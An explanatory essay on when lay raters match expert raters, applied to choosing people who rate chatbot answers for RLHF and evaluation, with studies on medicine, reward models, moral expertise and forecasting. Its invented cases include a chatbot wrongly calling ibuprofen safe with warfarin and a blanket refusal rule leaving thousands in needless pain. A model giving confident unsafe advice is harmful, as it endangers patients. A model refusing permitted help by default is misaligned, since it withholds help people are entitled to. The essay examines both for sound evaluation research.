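# When lay judgment outperforms expert judgment, and who should rate AI behaviour

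## Lay judgment, expert judgment and the use of human ratings in AI

Lay judgment is the judgment of people without special training or experience in the matter, and expert judgment is that of people who have it. Psychologists, forecasters and legal scholars have long compared the two, mostly to learn when a decision-maker can do without the expert. The comparison is now also useful in AI, because companies train systems such as chatbots partly on people's ratings of the systems' answers, and check finished systems in much the same way. Someone has to choose the raters, who could be ordinary members of the public, users, people affected by the system, or specialists.

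Suppose a patient on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The chatbot replies in four short sentences that he can, at the usual dose, with food, for a few days. The patient finds this clear and gives it full marks. A pharmacist marks it wrong, because taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding. On safety, the pharmacist's rating should plainly count. But the patient's rating adds some evidence that the kind of person who will read the answer can follow it, which matters because even a correct warning would be little use to him if he couldn't follow it.

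The case is invented, but Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. They took 150 questions from a telemedicine site, generated an AI answer to each, and asked four physicians to judge the answers' accuracy. They then showed members of the public a selection of these answers mixed with doctors' own, without telling them who or what had written each one. The public judged 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers valid, against 81% of the doctors' answers, and found the doctors' answers harder to understand.

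That experiment used an older language model, and newer ones seem to make fewer errors about medicines. *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information*, a review of mostly older systems, includes a comparison with a drug information centre in which ChatGPT was 50% accurate. In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, a later test on 20 cancer drugs, Microsoft's Copilot averaged 92.7% and Google's Gemini 97.6%. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but a rater today probably has to spot an occasional wrong answer among many right ones.

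### Who the raters are

A **lay rater** judges something without special training or experience in its subject. A **domain expert** has recognised training or practice in that subject. Both terms are relative to the subject, so a pharmacist is a domain expert on drug interactions and a lay rater of computer code.

A **crowd** is many lay raters who judge separately and whose answers are then combined, for instance by averaging or majority vote. A committee that discusses the matter first is not a crowd, because its members hear one another before they answer.

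**Local knowledge** is knowledge that people gain by living or working in a particular setting, often without any formal qualification. For example, a patient's daughter may know that he cannot read the leaflet that comes with his tablets and that he takes his evening dose with whisky. A pharmacy degree doesn't teach these facts about him, but whether advice will work for him depends on them.

The distinction between lay people and experts is unclear in practice. Welsh (2012), in *Expertise and the Wisdom of Crowds*, says that expertise is surprisingly hard to define and that people often mistake length of experience for it.

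### Three different comparisons

"Laypeople judge as well as experts" can mean that one layperson matches one expert, that many laypeople together match one expert, or that many laypeople match many experts. Readers can easily mistake evidence for one of these claims for evidence for another, and the arithmetic of averaging shows why the claims are not interchangeable.

Suppose a typical lay estimate of some quantity misses by 10 units and a typical expert estimate by 4, in random directions. One expert will usually be closer than one layperson. When estimates are averaged, independent errors partly cancel, and the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of people. The average of 25 lay estimates therefore misses by about 10/√25 = 2 units, which is more accurate than a single expert, but the average of 25 expert estimates misses by only about 0.8.

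In this example, each member of the crowd was a worse judge than the expert, so the crowd beat him only because of its size. Welsh points out that averaging removes errors only when people's biases are unrelated. If everyone is biased in the same direction, the average will be too.

Which studies are relevant to a developer depends on its budget. If it can afford either one pharmacist or thirty lay raters, the relevant studies compare a crowd with a single expert. A developer that can afford a panel of pharmacists learns little from a study in which a crowd beat one expert.

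### What "outperform" is measured against

Showing that one group outperforms another requires a standard that applies to both. Four standards are in common use, and the same raters can rank differently depending on which one is used.

The cleanest yardstick is a later outcome. An election, for example, shows whose forecasts were right, and neither group controls the result. For AI answers, such outcomes are often slow to arrive or missing. Our patient might take the ibuprofen and come to no harm even though the advice was bad, so an investigator would need outcomes from many such patients.

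Facts such as a sum, a maximum dose or whether a program runs are quick to check, but they usually cover only part of an answer. One can look up whether two drugs interact, but not whether a warning about the interaction is alarming enough.

Expert consensus serves as the standard when outcomes and checkable facts are unavailable, and it is the natural choice in medicine. The last standard is the preferences of the people served. For example, patients are the authority on whether they find an explanation helpful, and a pharmacist who answers for them is guessing.

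Researchers who test raters need a **reference label** for each item, meaning the answer that they treat as correct. If the labels come from the consensus of an expert panel, lay raters cannot score higher than the panel, even when they are more accurate. Suppose a panel of pharmacists labels 100 chatbot answers and gets 5 of them wrong, while a layperson judges all 100 correctly. Measured against the panel's labels, she scores 95% and the panel scores 100%. She could match the panel's score only by reproducing all of its labels, including the mistakes.

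A researcher can partly address the problem by scoring a separate pharmacist, who took no part in the labelling, against the same panel. A crowd may well agree with the panel more closely than that pharmacist does, but this would show only that the crowd predicts the panel well, not that it judges medicines better than the panel.

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they test one diagnostic test against another. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the usual assumption that the reference test is perfect, so that every disagreement counts against the new test. As *Addressing the need for economic modelling* notes, a correct diagnosis can therefore be counted as an error. The new test can also look better than it is, if it and the reference tend to go wrong on the same patients. By the same logic, a lay rater who shares the experts' misconceptions will look well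 informed. The FDA, which regulates diagnostic tests in the US, distinguishes comparison with a reference standard from comparison with any other method, and the measures a test's label may report depend on which comparison was made. AI research would benefit from a similar distinction between agreeing with pharmacists and being accurate.

In the telemedicine study, for example, three "maybe" verdicts out of four were enough to put an answer in the low-accuracy group, so "low accuracy" did not always mean wrong. When physicians from the labelling panel knew which answers came from AI, they also rated them well below doctors' answers for accuracy, but six other physicians who did not know the source found no significant difference. Shekar and colleagues interpret this as expert bias against AI. If they are right, the public may have been somewhat less gullible than the main result suggests.

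### When raters answer different questions

Lay and expert raters can disagree without either being mistaken, because they may be answering different questions. Welsh raises this possibility for reviews of shows at the 2011 Adelaide Fringe, an arts festival that any act can join. He compared 1,436 amateur reviews with 365 professional ones. Amateurs gave an average of 4.33 stars out of 5 and professionals 3.55. On the 191 shows both groups reviewed, the correlation between their average ratings was only 0.32.

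Welsh suggests that professionals may have been judging artistic merit while amateurs reported how much they enjoyed themselves. He did not test this, and his data allow another explanation: amateurs buy tickets for shows they expect to like, and tend to write a review only when a show has moved them. Professionals differed from one another by about half a star on the same show, compared with 0.82 stars for amateurs, but this closer agreement does not make them a better guide for someone who wants a fun evening.

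Studies of medical chatbots often ask experts and laypeople different questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave the same AI answers to five physicians and ten laypeople. The physicians rated accuracy, completeness and potential harm, among other things, while the laypeople rated how easy the answers were to understand, how easy they were to act on and how trustworthy they seemed. The physicians' ratings differed across the three chatbots, but the laypeople rated all three about equally. For ChatGPT, answers that physicians rated as more accurate tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. For Gemini, higher accuracy went with higher lay trust. I would not rely on either correlation with so few raters, and the study cannot show that the laypeople misjudged accuracy, because they didn't rate it.

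Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, found a similar mismatch between lay people and clinicians. Lay satisfaction with AI replies was highest for heart questions, while clinicians rated replies about hormonal conditions highest for information quality and empathy. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, reports that higher empathy ratings sometimes coincided with less agreement with scientific consensus and more potential for harm.

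The patient on warfarin was in effect answering "Can I follow this?", while the pharmacist was answering "Is this true and safe?" A form with a single "quality" rating mixes the two answers.

### From comparisons to a trained system

Much AI training uses exactly such a single box. In a **preference comparison**, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The people who do this work come from a **rater pool**, the group from which a developer draws its raters. Their choices feed into **reinforcement learning from human feedback**, or RLHF, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in three steps:

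1. Developers train a language model to follow instructions and answer questions.
2. They collect preference comparisons and use them to train a **reward model**, a second model that predicts how people would score an answer.
3. The language model generates many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

No one needs to look at the answers in the third step. The reward model replaces the raters and applies whatever patterns it learned from them to answers they never saw.

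To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It gives each answer a score *r* and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. If the reassuring reply about ibuprofen (A) scores 2.1 and a correct but fussier warning (B) scores 1.0, the gap is 1.1, and the formula gives a probability of 0.75 that a rater picks A. Training fits the scores to raters' choices. It penalises the reward model by −log *P* for each comparison, where *P* is the probability the model assigned to the answer the rater chose. At a gap of 1.1, a rater who picks A adds a penalty of 0.29 and a rater who picks B adds 1.39. If 75 patients out of 100 pick A, a gap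 of about 1.1 minimises the total penalty.

With pharmacists as raters, perhaps only 10 in 100 would pick A. The best-fitting gap is then about −2.2, and training pushes the chatbot towards the warning. A pool with equal numbers of patients and pharmacists would choose A 42.5% of the time, for a gap of about −0.3. That is close to a tie, although neither group was close to one. (A real reward model learns from many prompts at once, so it would not fit any single pair this exactly.)

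The score has no fixed meaning beyond the choices behind it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says it represents whatever aspects of an answer the raters were using, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, adds that a reward model combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste into one number. He says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, as with two poems about a goldfish. The ibuprofen question has a right answer, but a preference comparison treats it the same way as the poems.

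RLHF is now only one part of training. For mathematics and code, developers can often reward answers that pass an automatic check, and AI systems can supply some of the preference labels that people once gave. People also rate finished systems. Visitors to the public site Arena compare answers from two anonymous models, many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and reviewers can read samples of a system's work to catch failures. These ratings serve different purposes, so a group of raters that suits one may not suit another.

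### Scoring the raters

Suppose a lay rater reads 100 chatbot answers about medicines and flags the ones she thinks are harmful. A panel of pharmacists has supplied the reference labels.

| | Panel: harmful | Panel: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay rater flags it | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Lay rater passes it | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

**Sensitivity** is the share of real cases that a rater detects, here 12 of 20, or 60%. **Specificity** is the share of non-cases that the rater correctly passes, here 72 of 80, or 90%. Both terms come from medical testing. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* explains that researchers compute them against the best available test. Errors in that reference test carry over into both measures. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* found that when a test and its reference both rest on unreliable expert readings, the usual calculation understates sensitivity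 and specificity.

The rater and the panel agree on 84 answers out of 100. That sounds good until one considers a lazy rater who passes everything. He agrees with the panel on 80, with a sensitivity of zero. **Kappa** corrects for this by asking how much agreement goes beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. The lay rater and the panel each call 20% of the answers harmful, so *p*ₑ = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. The lay rater's kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50, halfway between chance and perfect agreement, and the lazy rater's is 0.

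Kappa doesn't require a reference label, so researchers can also use it to measure how far experts agree with each other. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a hypothetical case in which five experienced obstetricians read the same 20 fetal heart traces. Two of them agree on 85% of the traces, with a kappa of 0.69. The number each obstetrician marks as abnormal ranges from 6 to 12, so a lay reader's score would depend on which obstetrician supplied the labels.

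## Deciding what a rating is meant to establish

Before choosing raters, a developer has to decide what it will do when their ratings contradict its own opinion. It could correct the ratings, learn from them or obey them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that raters have a different job in each case, and that developers seldom make clear which job they want done.

In the role Coyne calls **extension**, raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every answer. A rater should answer as the designers would, and they can overrule her if they think she got one wrong. In the **evidence** role, her rating gives the designers a reason to change their minds. In the **authority** role, it gives them a reason to act on it even if they still disagree, much as a council vote to close a road binds an official who thinks the vote was foolish. A single rater doesn't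 have this authority, but Coyne thinks a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative selection of the public and the company agrees to be bound by their judgments. Such a group is a **representative panel**, chosen to mirror a population so that its judgments can stand for that population's.

Evidence can concern facts or a community's views. Whether a dose of warfarin is dangerous doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. Whether a joke offends people in Leeds depends entirely on people in Leeds, so a few hundred of them picked at random are better evidence than a professor of comedy. Coyne's advice for each case is roughly this:

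| Role | Whom to recruit | How to word the question | How to check the ratings | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | "Which answer best fits company policy?" | Compare them with the designers' own labels and with each other | Usually a single verdict, such as the majority's |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | "Given what you know, is this true?" | See whether raters agree | Usually a single verdict |
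| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Use neither designers' labels nor agreement | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample of the public | "Should the system be allowed to say this?" | Use neither designers' labels nor agreement | By a rule one can defend as fair |

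Suppose 70 of 100 raters say the maximum dose of a tablet is four a day, and 30 say eight. It makes sense to go with the majority and treat the 30 as mistaken, though looking the dose up would be better still, since raters can share a mistake. If the same 100 people report whether a joke offends them and 30 say yes, those 30 aren't mistaken. The finding is that the joke offends 30% of the raters, and a majority verdict of "not offensive" discards that information. For the same reason, a low kappa, which means raters agree little beyond chance, is a bad sign when people are judging doses but not when the members of a panel really do differ.

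### Tone, offence, politics and doses

One of the four questions to which Coyne applies the scheme is whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral. He recommends extension because the question has no correct answer and the product belongs to the company. If the company wants to know what its customers like, it can still collect evidence about them to serve its own aims.

He recommends using evidence about the community's views to decide whether a chatbot may reproduce offensive words from a popular song. The developer still has to decide which community to consider, because a word that bothers 5% of a country may bother most of the people it describes.

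His political example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. He treats this as a question of authority, even though the election had a winner, because the choice between answering and refusing affects the public and people reasonably disagree about it. That works only if the panel votes on the policy, not on who won. If a third of the members think the loser won, their votes are not evidence about the count. Coyne adds that a panel's discretion can be limited, which would allow a rule that the panel may have the chatbot decline to answer but may not have it give a false answer.

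Whether a chatbot has given the right dose of a medicine is a question of fact. He recommends using raters here because, he says, designers have no advantage over them. This is true of most programmers, but most raters know no more about doses than programmers do, so the recommendation makes sense only together with his advice to recruit people who know the subject.

The ibuprofen answer raises several of these questions at once. Coyne would therefore collect separate ratings for each aspect of an answer, with different raters where necessary. This costs more, and someone still has to decide how to weigh a pleasant tone against a wrong dose. He points out that this decision again requires choosing between extension, evidence and authority.

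### What goes wrong when roles mix

Suppose a developer wants to know how many people mind certain jokes about religion, and recruits 100 raters who mirror the public. Thirty of them mind the jokes, but the designers don't. The developer first gives all the raters 20 test items labelled by the designers, and 8 of the items are such jokes. The 30 disagree with the designers on those 8 items and agree on the other 12, so they score 60%. The developer drops everyone who scores below 75%, and none of the remaining 70 raters say they mind the jokes.

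Coyne calls this self-defeat, meaning that one part of the process undoes the purpose of another. The cutoff is realistic, since OpenAI used 75% as a soft threshold for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Such a filter was reasonable there, though, because the stated aim was to copy the designers' preferences.

A vague instruction causes what Coyne calls fragmentation. If a developer asks raters to make sure answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", one may apply company policy, another her own conscience, and a third his guess at what his neighbours would think. The reward model then learns from a mixture of answers to different questions. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why raters so often disagree, though he doesn't test it.

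Misattribution comes from what the company tells people. It might announce that a representative panel sets its chatbot's rules while quietly keeping the power to overrule it. If the chatbot then does harm, the public will partly blame a panel that never had control.

Some of these purposes can be combined. Extension and evidence go together when designers want their chatbot to say whatever competent pharmacists would say, because extending the designers' judgment then means recruiting pharmacists. Evidence and authority can also go together. People accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to get things right and partly because of how the court chose the jurors. Authority and extension can't be combined, because a panel that must agree with the designers has no independent say.

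### Are there moral experts?

Many questions about AI behaviour are moral ones, such as whether a chatbot should help a man persuade his dying mother that her dog is still alive. If some people are reliably good at answering such questions, a developer could treat the questions as factual and hire those people, as it would hire pharmacists for questions about drugs. Moral philosophers are the obvious candidates. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* surveyed 4,087 philosophers from 96 countries. The vast majority, who were judging their own profession, believed that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training helps people acquire it, though they disagreed about what it consists of.

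Researchers have no agreed set of correct moral answers, so they use a weaker test, which is whether a person's verdict changes with details that shouldn't matter. Someone whose verdict on an act depends on the order of the questions must be wrong in at least one of the orders. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of dilemmas to philosophers, other academics and people without advanced degrees, and varied which dilemma came first. The verdicts of all three groups shifted by similar amounts.

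A follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested whether experts would do better with more specialised knowledge and time to reflect. It compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 who had graduate degrees in other fields. In one dilemma, Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to shove a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. Some participants saw a variant of Push called Drop, in which a lever drops the victim onto the track. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Half of them had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.

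Switch scored 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Of the participants who saw Switch before Push, 24% rated the two acts as equally bad or good, compared with 45% of those who saw Push first. Philosophers shifted about as much as everyone else. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated both cases equally was 26% in one order and 56% in the other. The shift was smaller among the other philosophers, from 42% to 52%, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

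Wording mattered even more. In one scenario, a disease was going to kill 800 people, and participants could either save 200 for certain or take a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described how many people would be saved, and 79% did when the same options described how many would die. The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%. Participants in the reflection group took much longer to answer, but order and wording affected them just as much.

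One result from 2012 did not replicate. In that experiment, 62% of philosophers who saw the dilemmas in one order endorsed the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect, compared with 46% of those who saw them in the other order. In the follow-up, the figures were 59% and 62%. This slightly strengthens the case for having ethicists help write general rules.

Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five effects of this kind on moral philosophers and lay people and found a small hint of expertise. Lay people shifted somewhat more overall, but not significantly. In a scenario about diverting a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman, the choice between the words "saved" and "killed" swayed lay people but had no significant effect on philosophers. Wiegmann later acknowledged that the effect on lay people would not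 remain significant after correction for multiple tests, though he would still bet that it is real.

Rini gives the best defence of the philosophers in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*. Philosophers have taught and written about these dilemmas for years, so one would expect them to report opinions they already hold. The order of the dilemmas then couldn't affect their answers, whether or not they are experts. Yet it did affect a minority, including about 34% of ethics specialists on the principle about means and side effects in the 2012 experiment. Rini suggests that these people may have answered carelessly, never formed a view, or known that their view wavered. None of this would discredit the stable, confident judgments on which philosophers try to build theories. It would be more serious if philosophers wrongly believed their opinions were settled, but the 2012 experiment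 did not ask them whether they believed this.

The follow-up did, and philosophers who said they had a stable opinion beforehand, or expertise on these very dilemmas, shifted no less than the others, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest advantage. Buckwalter adds, in *Comment on “How not to test for philosophical expertise”*, that Rini's premises about how philosophers respond to familiar cases lack evidence. These points weaken the reply considerably, but Rini also proposed a better test, in which the same philosophers are questioned at two different times and their confidence is recorded.

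Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, estimated what share of verdicts depended on the irrelevant detail in a range of experiments. For example, if 24% of people gave a certain verdict in one order and 45% gave it in the other, the method implies that 21 people in 100 would have answered differently and 79 would not. On average across the experiments, about 80% of verdicts were unchanged. This is an upper limit, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. If 30 people switched one way and 9 the other, the total could still change by only 21. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that comparing separate groups cannot measure the effect accurately, so they gave both versions to the same people.

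A developer therefore has little reason to give an ethicist's quick verdict on a dilemma more weight than anyone else's. It also has good reason to randomise the order of questions for both groups. But these experiments didn't test whether ethicists are good at finding ambiguities in a draft rule or objections that its writers missed, and it may well be worth hiring them for that.

### Knowing better and having the right to decide

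Even if moral experts exist, that doesn't settle whether they should be in charge. The political philosopher David Estlund, in a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan in the online journal Cato Unbound (2006), called the step from "I know best" to "I should decide" the expert/boss fallacy. His argument doesn't require everyone to be equally wise. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, he considers rule by those who know best, and starts from the idea that any ruling arrangement needs a justification acceptable to people with a wide range of reasonable views, though not to everyone. Some citizens could reasonably doubt that economists should run the country. For Estlund, that is enough to defeat the economists' claim to authority, even if they are right about the economy.

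Caplan replied in Cato Unbound that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us". Estlund, in *On Bosses*, agreed that majorities boss people too, and said he had never denied that bosses can be legitimate. Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, goes further than Caplan and argues that Estlund's objection, if it worked, would also defeat democracy and every other plausible system.

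Suppose, for example, that a developer is considering a safety rule that would forbid its chatbot to answer any question about taking painkillers with warfarin and have it send these users to a pharmacist instead. Pharmacists estimate that, for every 100,000 questions, the rule would prevent 5 serious bleeds and leave 3,000 people in pain over a weekend when they could safely have taken something. (These numbers are invented.) Few reasonable people would dispute that pharmacists should make this estimate, so Estlund's test doesn't exclude them from making it. But pharmacists' expertise doesn't establish whether preventing 5 bleeds justifies leaving 3,000 people in pain, so a pharmacist who goes straight from the estimate to the ban has committed the fallacy.

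A public panel's authority needs a justification too, so it doesn't follow that a panel should decide. Estlund is also writing about laws, which people can't opt out of, whereas most adults can close one chatbot and open another. A company can probably adopt a cautious rule for its own product without asking anyone to vote. The argument has more force where users have no alternative, such as when a health service makes its chatbot the only way to get an appointment.

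*Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique, argues that Estlund's objection does not block every form of expert rule, and Anne Jeffrey defends a limited form that fits this case quite well. She would let specialist institutions issue directives that leave citizens several workable options. Pharmacists could rule out any answer that calls the combination safe, and a panel could then choose between a refusal, a warning, and a warning with safer alternatives. But the pharmacists would also decide how dangerous an option must be before they rule it out, and if they ruled out all but one, they would have made the whole decision.

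### Ratings without a settled opinion

A panel can hardly represent the public's view on a question if its members have no view on it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings express no stable preference. Survey researchers found in the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, and may answer quite differently months later. On other questions, people form a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

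Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both patterns in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which the same person scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person said "Hello" to a chatbot on three occasions and scored the same polite offer of help 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases and constructed one on the spot in 14. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

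The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so they don't show how common the problem is. The paper's wider counts don't establish this either, because they differ widely. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of similar items (20%) received inconsistent scores according to the main text, but 24,138 of 43,933 (55%) did according to an appendix that used the same similarity threshold.

A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various requests to an AI are. For three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave a score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. Leaving out the more inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests.

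That last figure depends on a questionable measure. The researchers counted people as inconsistent if their ratings varied a lot across requests on the same theme, relative to a baseline for each person. Requests on one theme can differ in how harmful they are, so the measure may penalise people who notice those differences. Someone who rates every request about self-harm at 95 will look very consistent. The researchers also say it is still unknown whether filtering raters in this way produces a better reward model.

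Still, even a minority of unsettled answers can distort training. Suppose that 60% of raters have a settled preference between two answers and the other 40% choose at random. If the developer asks everyone again, 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% will give the same answer, which may seem reliable enough. If nine in ten of the settled raters prefer answer A, the overall share for A is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%. The best-fitting gap in the reward model's scores falls from 2.2 to about 1.0, so the preference looks about half as strong as it is among settled raters. Raters without a preference also don't always choose at random. If they tend to pick the longer answer, the reward model will learn to score longer answers higher.

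When raters are meant to apply the designers' judgment, they need a good grasp of what the designers want rather than preferences of their own, so clearer instructions may fix inconsistent answers. Someone judging whether a dose is correct doesn't need a preference either, and if she changes her answer on a second look, she was probably guessing. Inconsistent answers do the most damage when a developer wants evidence about a community's views, because a result of 60% to 40% may reflect the wording of the question more than the views themselves. Repeating a few items, rewording some and swapping the order of the answers would expose much of this at little cost, and raters should be able to say that they have no opinion. These checks will miss a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting", because her answers will be consistent.

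If a rating is meant to carry authority, a vote can be binding even if some voters were unsure, as in every election. But if a small change of wording would reverse the result, it is hard to say that the panel decided anything. Removing the inconsistent raters is a poor remedy. In PluriHarms, traits such as age and politics explained little of who was inconsistent, so a panel without those raters might still look representative. It would be stricter than the public it represents, though, because the more consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points more harmful on average. It would be better to give the members more information and time, and then ask them again.

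## Checking whether experts are more accurate on the question

For questions of fact, a developer wants raters who know the subject. The usual way to find them is by degrees, years of practice and reputation among colleagues. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested how well these signs predict accurate answers. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 life scientists and related professionals, from relative novices to people with decades of experience. The participants introduced themselves, then privately rated themselves and one another from 0 to 10 on how well each would answer questions about the workshop's subject. They then answered five to ten such questions with known answers.

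The participants largely agreed about who the experts were. People's ratings of themselves correlated with the other participants' ratings of them at between 0.68 and 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match, even in workshops where most of them were strangers. More experienced people got higher ratings. But people's ratings had no statistically significant link to the accuracy of their answers in any of the six workshops.

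This doesn't prove that reputation is worthless. When people answered a second time, mostly after discussing their first answers, the higher-rated participants tended to be closer to the truth in five of the six workshops, with correlations of up to 0.47. Groups of 13 to 25 people answering a handful of questions are too small to rule out a moderate advantage. But this evidence doesn't give a developer good reason to pay double for a famous name.

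### When experience produces skill

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while Klein had studied firefighters and others whose snap decisions were very good. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition needs a regular environment, where cues reliably predict what happens next, and a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

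Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. The signs were real, and the nurses had learned them by seeing many sick babies. A trader who picks individual stocks doesn't meet the first condition. Even thirty years of practice can't teach him to predict prices from public information, because if that information reliably predicted a price, the price would already reflect it.

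Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and his predictions kept coming true because he was infecting them.

The psychologist James Shanteau had made a similar distinction between occupations in *Competence in experts* (1992). He argued that researchers disagreed about experts partly because they had studied different fields. Those who found experts unimpressive had looked mainly at fields such as clinical psychology, while those who admired them had looked mainly at fields such as physics. In Shanteau's theory, competence depends on having a suitable task as well as on knowledge and mental skills. In his lists, which Kahneman and Klein reproduce, livestock judges, astronomers, test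 pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors did well, while stockbrokers, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts did poorly.

Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Weather forecasters, for example, predict hail less well than temperature or ordinary rain. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) found that the accuracy of temperature and rain forecasts varied much more from task to task than from one forecaster to another. A developer therefore needs to know whether a doctor is good at the particular judgment on the rating form, rather than whether she is a good doctor in general.

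An expert's confidence doesn't establish that she is more accurate on the question. People often feel confident because their information is consistent, and even weak information can be very consistent. Kahneman and Klein also warn that people can't tell their skilled intuitions from their unskilled ones.

The two conditions apply to judgment that people learn from their own experience. A pharmacist can know that ibuprofen is risky with warfarin without having watched patients bleed, because she can look up other people's research. The conditions do apply to her unaided hunch about whether a particular patient will follow the advice, and she may seldom find out if it was right.

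### Forecasting an experiment

DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, compared experts with several kinds of non-experts on the same questions, about an outcome that none of them could influence. The two economists paid online workers to press the A and B keys in turn for ten minutes, with a point for each pair. Nearly 10,000 people took part, about 550 in each of 18 treatments, which differed in essentially one paragraph about rewards. In one treatment, workers earned 4 cents per 100 points. In another, the Red Cross got the money. In a third, workers got no bonus but read that many earlier participants had scored more than 2,000.

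The forecasters first saw the average scores in three treatments: 1,521 points with no bonus, 2,029 with a cent per 100 points and 2,175 with ten cents per 100 points. They then predicted the averages in the other 15. The experts were 208 academics, mostly economists and psychologists with an interest in behaviour. DellaVigna and Pope also recruited 147 PhD students in economics, 158 undergraduates, 160 MBA students and 762 workers from the site where the experiment had run. Every group could earn money for accuracy. Neither author saw the 15 results until the academics had sent in their forecasts.

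The table gives the average miss, in points, and the rank correlation, which is 1 if a forecaster puts the treatments in the right order and 0 if their order is unrelated to the correct one. As expected, the group averages do better than individuals throughout.

| Forecasters | Miss, one person | Miss, group average | Rank correlation, one person | Rank correlation, group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
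| Academic experts | 169 | 93 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| PhD students | 171 | 92 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Undergraduates | 188 | 88 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| MBA students | 198 | 101 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Online workers | 272 | 147 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

Individual experts predicted the size of the scores more accurately than undergraduates, MBA students and especially online workers. This was also true when DellaVigna and Pope squared the errors so that large misses counted for more. PhD students roughly tied with the experts. Random guesses between 1,500 and 2,200, about the range of the three scores everyone had seen, would have missed by 225 points on average, and the typical online worker missed by more.

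But individuals in all the groups, including the experts, were about equally good at ranking the treatments, and the online workers' average forecast had the highest rank correlation in the table. The workers had a fair idea of which rewards would motivate people more, but many made forecasts that were too low overall. A quarter of them underestimated the overall average by at least 200 points.

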